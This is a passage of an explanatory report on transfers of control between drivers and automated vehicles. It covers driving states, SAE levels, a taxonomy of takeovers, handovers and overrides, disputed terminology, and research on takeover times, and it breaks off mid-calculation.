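# Transfer of control between people and automated systems: takeover, handover and override

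## What it means to be in control

A transfer of control happens when a task, or part of it, passes from a person to an automated system or the other way round. A driver starts a transfer by switching on a motorway assistant, and an autopilot starts one when it disconnects and leaves the pilots to fly. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took their early cases from process plants and aircraft, and much of their recent work concerns cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. Either the person or the system can start a transfer, and either can have the task afterwards, which gives four kinds: takeover, handover, human override and automation override. Telling them apart requires knowing who was in control before and after, which can be hard to settle because people use "in control" to mean several things that usually occur together.

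### Performing, monitoring, authority and responsibility

In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) start by defining control as influencing a situation so that it develops towards the agent's preferences or stays within them. Their example is a person carrying a small table. If a second person picks up the other end, the two share control. A simple wagon under the other end bears weight but has no control, whereas a robot that senses obstacles and keeps the table clear of them does share control. A third person who stands by and calls out directions also influences the movement, which might count as control in a broad sense. Engineers mostly use the word more narrowly, for direct, physical action on the thing that moves, so that being in control of a task means performing it.

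Being in control can mean performing a task, having the right to decide who performs it, or being responsible for the result. In a cockpit with two pilots, one flies while the other assists and watches. The captain may take the controls at any time, and so keeps the right to decide who flies even while the co-pilot is flying. If the less experienced co-pilot causes an accident while flying, the captain will usually share the blame.

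Monitoring means keeping track of the task and its surroundings, whoever is performing it. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) uses "authority" to mean what an agent may and may not do. This includes permission to perform the task and permission to change who performs it. A car's software has only the first if it may steer for as long as the driver likes and may suggest a change but never impose one. The second permission matters more for transfers, so from here on "authority" means the right to decide who controls. Responsibility is the duty to see that the task goes well and the liability to blame if it does not. Software cannot be held responsible for an accident in that sense, so its share of the responsibility falls on the people who built or approved it.

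All of this presupposes ability, which includes time and information as well as skill. An excellent driver with half a second left before an impact does not have the ability to avoid it. A well-designed system keeps the three in order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should have authority over more of a task than they can handle, or be held responsible for more of it than they had the authority to decide. An arrangement breaks this rule if the system does all the driving but the person takes all the blame, or if a sleeping driver still has the final say.

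Problems also arise when a person's belief about who is in control doesn't match the system's record. If a driver believes the car is steering, but the car's software has registered the driver as steering, nobody steers. The driver's error is called mode confusion, a false belief about what the system is currently controlling. If both act as though they have control, they push against each other, which is unpleasant but usually easier to correct than a car that no one is driving.

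### Driving states

Recording who is doing what at each moment makes it possible to say exactly when control has passed. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) provides a model for doing this in cars. It divides driving into speed control, steering and monitoring. Speed control and steering each have an on/off switch for the driver and another for the automation. A number called alpha measures how closely the driver is monitoring. It is 1 when the driver is fully aware of the situation and 0 when he takes in nothing, for instance because he is asleep. Six combinations of these values are the model's static driving states, in which either the driver or the automation, but not both, performs each control task.

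| State | Speed | Steering | Driver's monitoring (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | driver | driver | 1 |
| 2.1 | automation | driver | 1 |
| 2.2 | driver | automation | 1 |
| 3 | automation | automation | 1 |
| 4 | automation | automation | between 0 and 1 |
| 5 | automation | automation | 0 |

State 1 is ordinary driving. State 2.1 is driving with adaptive cruise control, which maintains the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. In this scheme, a transition is any change from one state to another. When a driver who has been reading resumes control of both steering and speed, the car moves from State 4 to State 1.

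The table leaves out two kinds of case. The first is the distracted manual driver. Lu and colleagues call this state "irresponsible" and set it aside, though their model could accommodate it. The second is when both switches of a pair are off. They don't count this as a driving state because neither agent performs the task, but they note that the automation may then attempt a pre-programmed action to make the car safe.

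States 3, 4 and 5 differ only in what the driver is paying attention to. If he looks down at a phone, the car passes from State 3 to State 4. Lu and colleagues class this as a monitoring transition, separate from transitions of control. The separation makes sense because the automation steers and sets the speed both before and after the glance. Monitoring does not pass between the driver and the automation either, since the model assumes that the automation monitors all the time and the driver is a second observer when he watches. A change in monitoring does affect how well the next transfer of control will go, because a driver who has drifted from State 3 to State 5 has more to recover before he can drive. He can reach State 5 without pressing a button or noticing that anything has changed.

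Alpha is a crude measure, because two drivers with the same value may have missed quite different things, one a lorry in the next lane and the other a speed limit. The model is used to identify which state a car is in, and doesn't determine how much a particular driver knows.

### Traded and shared control

In each state in the table, only one agent at a time controls the steering and only one controls the speed, which is called traded control. In shared control, both agents act on the same task at once. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the distinction to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots in the 1970s.

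In the model of Lu and colleagues, shared control means that both switches of a pair are on and each agent's contribution has a weight. In simplified form, for steering:

steering command = K<sub>driver</sub> × driver's input + K<sub>automation</sub> × automation's input

Some designs blend the two inputs electronically in roughly this way. Others let the driver and the automation apply force to the same steering wheel, so the driver feels the automation's input through his hands. Gradually changing the weights can then shift control with no single moment of transfer.

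The boundaries of shared control are not settled. An early definition by Sheridan included cases where a person directly controls some variables and supervises the control of others. That would include State 2.1, in which the driver steers and the car sets the speed. If each task is considered separately, though, State 2.1 is traded control, because only one agent controls each task. Abbink and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the person and robot to interact in the same cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes warning systems, which only help the person perceive, and stability control in a high-performance aircraft or car when the corrections are faster than any human could make.

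The one large advantage of traded control is that the person can safely attend to something else. In their view, it works when the system can identify every situation that needs a person and give notice early enough for the person to respond well. They expect shared control to be safer where the automation's limits change quickly with weather or traffic, because the person never leaves the task. They concede that solid evidence for this is lacking. Researchers, themselves included, had mostly compared shared control with manual control, which does not show whether shared control solves the problems of traded control.

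### Level 2 and level 3

The usual vocabulary for automated cars assumes traded control. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering society, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most for transfers of control.

At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver must watch the road throughout. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises the driver's role as "you drive, you monitor". At level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry association, the person then has no obligation to watch the road or supervise the system, but must remain available to resume driving. The standard's term for this person is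 a "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, adds that the person must respond to evident failures of the vehicle as well as to requests from the system. In an example from a companion entry, FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), a level 3 system built for congested motorways encounters emergency workers directing traffic off at an exit after a crash. The system issues a request, and the person in the driver's seat resumes driving.

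The system in that example has reached the edge of its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. In practice, these domains have been narrow. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes level 3 systems that until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h.

The levels describe what each party is supposed to do, while driving states describe what is actually happening, so the two can differ. SAE International states explicitly that a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A level 2 car is meant to be driven in State 3, but a driver who reads his messages puts it in State 4 without changing its level. The standard also leaves out automatic emergency braking and other momentary interventions because they do not perform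 the driving task on a sustained basis, so some of the clearest cases in which a system takes control from a person have no level.

Manufacturers sell "level 2+" cars, which allow hands-free driving on motorways. One of the people behind the standard told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, that there is no such level, because the person in the driver's seat either has to supervise or does not. The distinction matters legally because, according to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable while a level 3 system is driving, but the driver remains responsible at level 2+. The market has lately moved towards level 2+. BMW is discontinuing its level 3 system in this year's facelift of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. As a result, more drivers will have their hands free but still have to supervise.

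### Why transfers are hard for people

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who thinks the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Both duties are hard because they need skills and knowledge that a person acquires by doing the task, which the operator no longer does.

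The simplest part of being in control is skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may perform like a beginner. The swings create extra work and make it hard for the operator to tell whether the plant has a fault or he has misjudged his own action. Knowledge of how the process works also fades, and people build it up only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

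Awareness of a situation takes time to build. "Ironies of Automation" notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information. When a takeover is necessary, something has probably already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither.

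Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This limit may not apply to driving, because traffic gives people more to look at. She also argued that even an attentive person can miss a developing fault, because automatic control can hide it by compensating for it until it is too large to contain.

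Researchers call the combined effect the out-of-the-loop problem. Control is a loop of perceiving, choosing and acting, and a person who has stopped acting tends to lose perception as well. Bainbridge argued from other people's studies, but later experiments broadly support the argument. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which the side effects of automation, such as poor performance after a failure, grew with the degree of automation.

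Merat and Louw describe one of their driving-simulator studies, in which the automation failed without warning. Each participant made two drives. In one, they read words on signs above or beside the road, which kept their eyes up. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a screen near the gear lever. After the failure in the drive with the arrow search, they took longer to resume control, strayed from their lane more often and moved their eyes more erratically. The researchers labelled the drives level 2 and level 3, though the difference between them was a distracting task. The experiment therefore shows how looking away affects drivers who get no request to take over, but not how the same drivers would have done with a timely one.

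Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she recommended regular practice, either through a short period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Airlines can require their pilots to do that training, but car makers have no comparable power over their customers.

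## Four kinds of transfer, by who starts it and who ends up in control

How hard a transfer is depends partly on who starts it. Drivers can pick the moment when they decide to steer for themselves, but not when the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain. In 2008, Martens and colleagues included this difference in a classification of transfers in cars. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the classification sorts transfers by who has control, who should get it, and who initiates the change.

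The answer to each of the three questions is either the driver or the automation, so there are eight combinations. In four of them the same agent has control before and after, so no transfer takes place. The other four are the kinds of transfer.

| | Person in control afterwards | System in control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System starts the transfer | takeover | automation override |
| Person starts the transfer | human override | handover |

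Martens and colleagues wrote each kind as a short formula in which D is the driver, A is the automation, the arrow shows which way control passes, and "i" marks the initiator. Di→A is a handover started by the driver, and D←Ai is a takeover started by the automation.

A year later, Toffetti, Wilschut and colleagues, including Martens, repeated the questions in *CityMobil* (2009), a simulator study, but asked who has control "and to what degree", and likewise who should get it. The addition matters because control can be transferred one task at a time. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control hands over speed control but keeps the steering.

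All four kinds can happen on one journey. Suppose a woman drives onto a motorway in a car with a level 3 system and presses a button to let it drive, which is a handover. Half an hour later the car comes to roadworks that it cannot deal with. It sounds a request and she resumes driving, which is a takeover. After the roadworks she switches the system on again, but later takes the wheel without any prompting to stop at a service station, which is a human override. Later, as she drives through a town, she looks away just as the van in front stops, and the car brakes before she does. The braking is an automation override, and it affects only the speed, since she is still steering.

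### Optional and mandatory transfers

Lu and colleagues revised the classification in 2016. They dropped the question of who has control beforehand, since with only two agents the answer follows from who has it afterwards. They also asked who *is* in control after the transfer, whereas Martens and colleagues had asked who *should* get control. The name of each kind abbreviates who initiates the transfer and who is in control after it, so AIDC stands for "automation initiates, driver in control".

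They then divided the four kinds by the reason for the transfer. A transfer is optional if the driver prefers it and no rule or requirement calls for it. It is mandatory if the agent in control has to give up the task, either because it can't carry on or because a rule requires it. This could have produced eight types, but they recognised only six.

| Kind | Optional example | Mandatory example |
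|---|---|---|
| Human override (DIDC) | switching off cruise control on a quiet motorway | stepping in after noticing a fault the car has not reported |
| Handover (DIAC) | switching on cruise control on a quiet motorway | giving the car control at the onset of a heart attack |
| Takeover (AIDC) | none | the car reaches its limits or detects a computer fault |
| Automation override (AIAC) | none | emergency braking |

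The two gaps follow from Lu and colleagues' argument that an automated system has no preferences and starts a transfer only when its programmed decision rules trigger one. A person can also transfer control simply because she wants to. They allow that artificial intelligence might one day become conscious and start transfers by choice, but they leave that possibility aside.

The argument is sound, but it addresses only how a system comes to start a transfer, not whether the transfer was needed. Some designs return control to the driver at intervals just to keep her engaged. In one condition of an experiment by Merat and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues review, drivers had to take control after every six minutes of automated driving. The automation could have continued, yet this transfer gets the same label as one that follows a computer fault. The label is more informative for transfers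 the driver starts, because it separates those she makes for convenience from those she has to make. When the system starts the transfer, it would be more useful to know whether it could safely have kept control.

Optional transfers can still be unsafe. Lu and colleagues consider them less critical because both agents can usually drive, but they point out that a driver may switch the automation on in snow, where she would drive better herself. She may also take control when the automation is the better driver, as in a platoon, a line of automated vehicles travelling fast with small gaps between them.

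A mandatory transfer may not happen. A driver having a heart attack may be unable to press the button, or may not realise how ill she is. If the car detects the problem and takes control, the transfer is an automation override instead of a handover. Lu and colleagues use a heart attack as an example of both.

### Who has to be made ready

In both kinds of override, the agent that starts the transfer also ends up in control. Lu and colleagues call these active transitions, and reason that whoever starts one is usually ready to take control. Takeovers and handovers are passive transitions, in which one agent starts the transfer and the other ends up in control. The agent giving up control then has to prepare the other and make sure it is able to drive.

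A takeover request has to get the attention of someone who may have been reading or asleep. In a handover, the driver has to know whether the automation can manage the road she is on. If she hands over control because she feels faint, the road may be one the automation was never designed for, and Lu and colleagues warn that the automation's control could be unstable. *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015), which presents an earlier version of the framework, gives a reason to worry less about handovers in general. The driver has been driving up to that point and can be expected to know the traffic and the state of the automation. Someone who receives a takeover request may know neither, and Lu and de Winter suggest that this is why most simulator experiments have been about takeovers.

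It's less clear that a driver who starts an override is prepared. In a doctoral thesis, Maggi (2022) objects that the out-of-the-loop problem affects a driver whatever her reason for resuming control. A driver who decides to overtake a lorry after reading for an hour may not know what is in the next lane. This argument comes from the thesis's introduction, not from an experiment. It is consistent, though, with the few studies of human override that Lu and colleagues found, in which drivers reacted more slowly at higher levels of automation.

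The claim that initiators are usually prepared is reasonable for optional overrides, provided the driver uses the time she has, but doubtful for mandatory ones. A driver who takes over because she wants to stop for a coffee, which is optional, can first check her mirrors and wait for a gap. If she takes over because the car is not slowing for a queue, which is mandatory, she still initiates the transfer but has no time to prepare.

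An automation override for emergency braking mostly needs information about the road, which the car already collects. Taking control from a driver who has fallen ill also requires information about the driver, and Lu and colleagues note that researchers do not yet understand well enough how physiological measurements relate to a driver's mental state. Wintersberger, Green and Riener argue in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* (2017) that a system that takes control must explain why, or try to calm the driver if she reacts badly.

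### Scheduled transfers and emergencies

A driver may get five minutes' notice of a takeover or only five seconds', so *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* (McCall, McGee and colleagues, 2019) classifies transfers by urgency (scheduled, non-emergency or emergency) as well as by whether the system or the driver starts them. Wintersberger and colleagues summarise an earlier version with four categories: scheduled, unscheduled and started by the system, unscheduled and started by the user, and emergency, which either the system or the user could start.

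A scheduled transfer is one the system can predict in advance, such as the end of the automated part of a motorway journey. Wintersberger and colleagues expected these to be routine, with at least two on every trip that uses a motorway, one on entering and one on leaving, but complained that researchers had concentrated on urgent transfers. The system can plan a scheduled transfer, but if the request comes too early, the driver may ignore it and decide for herself when to respond.

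McCall and colleagues used their categories to work out what the driver and the system are each responsible for at the first alert, during the transfer, and on the return to automated driving. They also interviewed insurers. They found gaps between current legal liability for accidents and the awareness that drivers need in different conditions. In terms of the previous section's ordering, a driver can be responsible for more than she can handle.

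Lu and colleagues considered adding urgency to their classification but decided against it. They argue that no clear criterion separates emergencies from other transfers that must happen soon, because urgency depends on the positions of the vehicles, the driver's reactions, the road and the visibility. Eight seconds may be plenty on an empty road and too little in heavy traffic. This is a good objection to a sharp boundary around emergencies, but a much weaker one to the distinction between scheduled and unscheduled transfers, which depends only on whether the system had advance information that the transfer was coming.

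### The dispute over the words

Researchers do not agree on what "takeover" and "handover" mean. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) traces the disagreement to a burst of papers that followed a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. That study used "take-over" for what a driver does after the car prompts her to resume control. The word spread within a year, and later authors began to use it for other things.

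To find out how, Maggi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for six spellings of the two words and reviewed more than 300 English-language papers on automated driving, published from 2013 onwards. For each paper, they recorded which terms appeared, how they were used, and which earlier paper was cited for them. They then selected 73 papers as the source of the inconsistencies, 58% of them published between 2013 and 2016, and left out recent papers that had simply taken their terms from earlier ones. Because they selected the 73 for causing confusion, the survey is good evidence of which meanings are in use and where they came from, but it can't show how common each one is.

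Some authors used "takeover" for the driver's part in a transfer, others used it for the whole transfer, and some extended it to any transfer that leaves the driver in control. "Handover" could mean the system's part in passing control to the driver, a transfer from the driver to the system, or the same thing as "takeover". None of these authors had adopted the taxonomies that Maggi and colleagues compared. The standards did little to settle the terms. An ISO standard on automated driving uses "takeover mode" for what the system does after a request, but "takeover time" for how long the driver takes to intervene.

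They solve this by using the two words for the two sides of every transfer. Whoever gives up control hands over, and whoever gains it takes over. To show who began the transfer, they call the side that requests it the initiator and the side that gets the request the receiver. When a car asks its driver to resume control, the car is the initiator and hands over, and the driver is the receiver and takes over. The receiver may refuse the request. The scheme can describe any transfer precisely, but it requires a phrase where a single word would be easier.

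Wintersberger and colleagues name transfers by direction. Any transfer to the driver is a "handover", even when the driver starts it, and any transfer to the system is a "handback". Their use of "handover" is the reverse of the one in the table at the start of this section.

| Kind of transfer | In the terms of Maggi and colleagues | In the terms of Wintersberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | system initiates and hands over; driver takes over | scheduled or imminent handover |
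| Handover | driver initiates and hands over; system takes over | user-initiated handback |
| Human override | driver initiates and takes over; system hands over | driver-initiated handover |
| Automation override | system initiates and takes over; driver hands over | system-initiated handback |

The European taxonomy that defines the fallback-ready user does not distinguish takeover from handover. CCAM Taxonomy's *Takeover* (2025) defines a takeover as a transfer of the driving task in either direction and lists "handover" as a synonym. A companion entry, CCAM Taxonomy's *Takeover time* (2025), defines takeover time as the time up to a significant, intentional intervention by the human driver, so a transfer from the driver to the car counts as a takeover but has no takeover time.

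Researchers have not settled on one usage since the survey. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) uses "takeover" both when the system requests it and when the driver resumes control without a request. Its literature review describes driver-initiated takeovers as a notable gap, so general searches for results on "takeovers" will mostly find results about system requests.

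From here on, each term has one meaning, whatever the researchers themselves called the transfer. A takeover is a transfer from system to person that the system starts, and a handover is a transfer from person to system that the person starts. In an override, the person or system that gains control starts the transfer without a request from the other. Gold and colleagues used "takeover" in a similar way, but they meant only the driver's part, while here it covers the whole transfer. "Handover" in a paper's title will often refer to what this report calls a takeover.

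### Hard cases

When a car tells its driver that the automation is available and she switches it on, Lu and colleagues count the transfer as started by the driver, because the decision is hers. An experiment by Toffetti and colleagues shows how strongly such a suggestion can influence drivers. Twenty-four people drove in a simulator where some stretches of road had a lane equipped for automated driving. When they reached one, a signal told them that the system was ready. More than 93% switched it on, and almost 85% did so within five seconds. In one version, a voice told them to push the button and then let go of the wheel and pedals. Although this was more an instruction than a suggestion, the transfer was still a handover, because a driver who ignored the voice would have gone on driving.

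A takeover request, like a suggestion, is a signal on which the driver acts, but the system counts as the initiator because the existing arrangement will end even if she does nothing. The automation will either switch off or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. If she ignores a suggestion, the existing arrangement continues. A dashboard message may not make clear which of the two it is. Wintersberger and colleagues raise this problem for cars with a workload manager, software that takes account of how busy the driver is. They ask whether a request from it is only a suggestion or whether the automation shuts off at some point. The answer depends on what the system is designed to do if the driver doesn't respond, however the message is worded.

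The same test shows that a rule can require a transfer without determining who starts it. A lane reserved for platoons, for example, might require every car in it to drive itself. Lu and de Winter classed entry to a platoon as an automation override in 2015, but Lu and colleagues used it a year later as an example of a mandatory handover. Either can be right, depending on how the car works. If the driver has to press a button before she joins, and otherwise stays in control, the transfer is a handover. If the car takes control at the entrance whatever she does, it is an automation override.

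Two failures can lead to different kinds of transfer even if the driver notices the same thing in both, that the car is not slowing down. In the first, the software detects a fault and switches itself off without warning. This is a takeover, because the system started the transfer to the driver, but there was no takeover request. Researchers measure takeover time from the request, so here they have to choose another starting point, such as the moment the automation stopped. In the second, the automation stays on but fails to detect a stopped lorry. The system has not started a transfer, so if the driver sees the lorry and brakes, she makes a mandatory human override, which Lu and colleagues describe as the only way out of danger in such a case.

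Some traffic-jam assistants disengage when the driver has had her hands off the wheel for too long, which Lu and colleagues put at 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. The driver's behaviour triggers the transfer, but the system starts it by applying a rule, so it is a takeover. This case is awkward because the automation may be working well, yet it gives control to a driver who may not be paying attention. Lu and colleagues record the result as State 1, manual driving with full monitoring. That should be the result, but a driver who has dozed off is not in State 1, even if the system has formally given her control of steering and speed.

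Switching off cruise control on an empty road is a human override, even though the word suggests a conflict and there is none here. The definition depends only on who started the transfer and who gained control, so it covers a driver who wants to drive as well as one who grabs the wheel to avoid a crash. Lu and colleagues do not count changing the set speed as a transfer, because the automation still controls the speed and the driver has only given it a new target.

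They also exclude a "temporary interruption" that leaves the driving state unchanged. But they count emergency braking as a transfer even though it lasts only moments, so a short duration can't be enough to exclude one. The test is whether a different agent carried out the task, even briefly. When emergency braking ends and the driver controls the speed again, control has passed a second time. If the system simply releases the brakes, that return fits the definition of a takeover, although hardly any research on takeovers deals with it.

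When control passes gradually, the kind of transfer is still clear from who started it and who had the task at the end, but it is harder to say when the transfer happened. Wintersberger and colleagues point out that most studies have control pass all at once, but a system could release the steering over several seconds or wait until the end of a manoeuvre. They ask when the transfer occurs in such cases, and the answer affects any measurement of how long it took.

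A transfer may also fail, for example when the driver ignores a takeover request or presses the button for an automated mode that the car cannot activate. Hoeger and colleagues gave such cases a separate notation in 2011. Lu and colleagues classify only completed transfers, working back from the result, because they think intentions are too difficult to define formally. This makes their categories easier to apply, but it excludes some of the cases that matter most for safety. Their classification omits the driver who fails to respond to a request, although they criticise the official levels of automation for being unclear about this case.

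The older question of who *should* get control handles failed transfers better. If a car issues a takeover request and the driver does not react, it is a failed takeover, because the driver should have got control and didn't. If she presses the button to give the car control and the car refuses, it is a failed handover. These names require only that the initiator has made clear who should get control, as a request or button press does. They leave open whether the other agent was right to refuse, which is a matter of authority.

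After a failed takeover, the system may still be in control. A car that slows down and stops in its lane is still driving itself, because it is carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Nobody is in control only when neither agent is performing the task, as when the automation has switched off and the driver has not noticed. None of the four kinds describes how control is lost in this way, since each begins with one agent in control and ends with the other. If the driver grabs the wheel three seconds after a silent disengagement, a record of who had control before and after will show an ordinary takeover and omit the three seconds when nobody was steering.

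## Takeover: how long a person needs when the system asks

A takeover starts when the car detects a situation it can't handle, before the driver knows about it. Suppose a woman is reading on a tablet while her level 3 car drives along a motorway at 130 km/h. The car detects roadworks ahead that it can't handle and sounds a takeover request. She has to notice and understand the sound, put down the tablet, look at the road, and get her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. Then she decides whether to brake or steer, and does it. After that first deliberate input, she still needs time to settle the car at a speed and position she is happy with.

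The steps overlap, since the driver's hands may reach the wheel before she has made sense of the road. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. Takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate input. It doesn't include the time the driver needs to regain steady control, so a driver with a short takeover time may still steer badly for several seconds.

### Where the clock stops

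Researchers measure takeover time over different intervals. An international standard, ISO 21959, ends it at the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, such as when her hands are back on the wheel or she presses a button to resume driving. Others wait until her steering or use of the pedals has some effect. If the woman with the tablet has her hands on the wheel after 1.6 seconds and brakes after 2.9, researchers could report either number as her takeover time.

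The choice can also change what a study finds. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. Researchers who stop timing at that point might conclude that heavy traffic makes no difference. If drivers take longer to decide what to do in traffic, the delay comes after their hands have reached the wheel, and researchers will record it only if they keep timing until the driver makes an actual input.

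Studies usually count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) traces these thresholds to the 2013 study by Gold and colleagues and lists later experiments that adopted them. Other researchers count any input, or use how sharply the wheel accelerates. Some threshold is necessary because a hand landing on the wheel moves it slightly. But the test doesn't measure what the driver meant to do. It counts a driver as having taken over if she knocks the wheel by 3 degrees while putting a tablet aside, but not if she checks her mirrors and sees that no correction is needed.

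Studies also differ in when they start timing the takeover. Zhang and colleagues included experiments with no takeover request, where timing began with an event on the road. They excluded experiments in which a request and a visible hazard came at different moments, because nobody could tell which one the drivers had responded to.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled data from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues repeat these figures but misleadingly describe them as coming from 520 takeover cases. Each of the 520 values is the mean or median for a group of drivers in one experimental condition, so the slowest individuals took longer than 19.79 seconds. The 19.79-second figure appears to come from an experiment by Politis and colleagues, in which drivers had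 no reason to hurry because the request was a 60-second countdown.

A second set of figures comes from real roads. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed tests of automated cars in California between 2014 and 2017. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), the state at first required manufacturers to report how long the driver took to resume manual control. Liang and colleagues list 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. From these they calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. This is close to the lowest of the four means, so most of the takeovers must have come from the manufacturers with the fastest drivers.

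Liang and colleagues think the gap between 2.72 and 1.14 seconds suggests that real cars and simulators can give quite different results. But a test driver in a prototype is there to watch for failures, while many participants in the simulator studies were reading, typing or watching a film when the request came. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of being on a real road from the effect of already watching the road.

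### What makes a takeover slower

The best evidence on causes comes from experiments that compared two conditions and kept everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences across such experiments.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | yes |
| handheld device in use | +1.33 s | yes |
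| second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | yes |
| some request instead of none | −0.58 s | yes |
| visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | yes |
| eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s | too few studies |
| sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | too few studies |
| driver could see the request coming | −0.54 s | too few studies |
| other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | too few studies |

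They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The baseline is an urgent takeover at level 3 or above, with an audible request, no other traffic, and a driver who is looking away from the road at something they aren't holding. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for this case. The prediction rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device, 2.58 if there is other traffic, and 3.43 if the takeover isn't urgent.

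Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Summala drew for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers *can* act and how fast they have reason to. A driver with plenty of time checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat before she takes the wheel. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* fits this explanation, since its participants were under no time pressure and took substantially longer than the published literature had reported. Average takeover time therefore partly reflects how hurried people were. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a low average, because the fastest responses tend to come from drivers in the most danger.

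Holding a device seems to lengthen takeover time more than mental distraction does. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of mentally demanding tasks, and they cite their own experiment in which moving the arms from the task to the wheel took longer than noticing and processing the request. Liang and colleagues write that demanding tasks lengthen takeover time in particular, but their own table gives this claim little support. Much of the table comes from an experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which a phone conversation changed the average by less than half a second in every condition and sometimes shortened it, while going from light to heavy traffic added between 0.8 and 1 second. Preoccupied drivers may still take over less well, but takeover time would not show this because it is measured only up to the first input, regardless of whether that input was a good one.

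The reviews disagree most openly about age. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* that older drivers generally take longer. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect in the six experiments that compared age groups, even though most of the groups were decades apart. Older people have slower reactions, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may also be more cautious and resume control promptly even when they don't have to. They may also be less absorbed in what they were doing before. If so, these tendencies would roughly offset their slower reactions on average.

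Liang and colleagues list 23 determinants and sort them into those that make the task harder, such as weather and traffic, and those that make the driver less capable, such as fatigue. They warn that the factors are hard to separate because they occur together. In Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, takeover times across studies were slightly *shorter* in situations that called for a more complex response, most likely because researchers tended to make those situations urgent as well.

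### From simulators to real roads

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Simulators may make drivers slower than they would be on a road, because they are in no danger and have less reason to hurry. Other features of the experiments make drivers look faster. In 92 of the experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and a driver's second takeover is about one second faster than her first. An owner whose car rarely asks for help is more like a participant on her first takeover. Researchers also left participants who never responded out of the averages, although designers most need to know about these people.

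Nobody knows how these biases add up, so 2.72 seconds is not a good estimate for drivers on the road. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy. There is no obvious reason why a handheld tablet would slow drivers in a simulator but not in a car, and Zhang and colleagues found that the simulator's realism did not significantly affect takeover time. These reviews include no comparable data on ordinary owners who are half asleep after being driven for an hour.

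### Why the mean is a poor guide

The time budget is the time from the request to the point the system cannot handle. At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so it covers about 98 m in 2.72 seconds, 361 m in 10 seconds and 715 m in 19.79 seconds. Suppose a manufacturer set the budget at the average takeover time, so that the request came 98 m before a blocked lane. A driver with an exactly average takeover time would first touch the brake as she reached the obstacle. Braking firmly, at 5 m/s², she would need a further

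v² / 2a = 36.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 130 m

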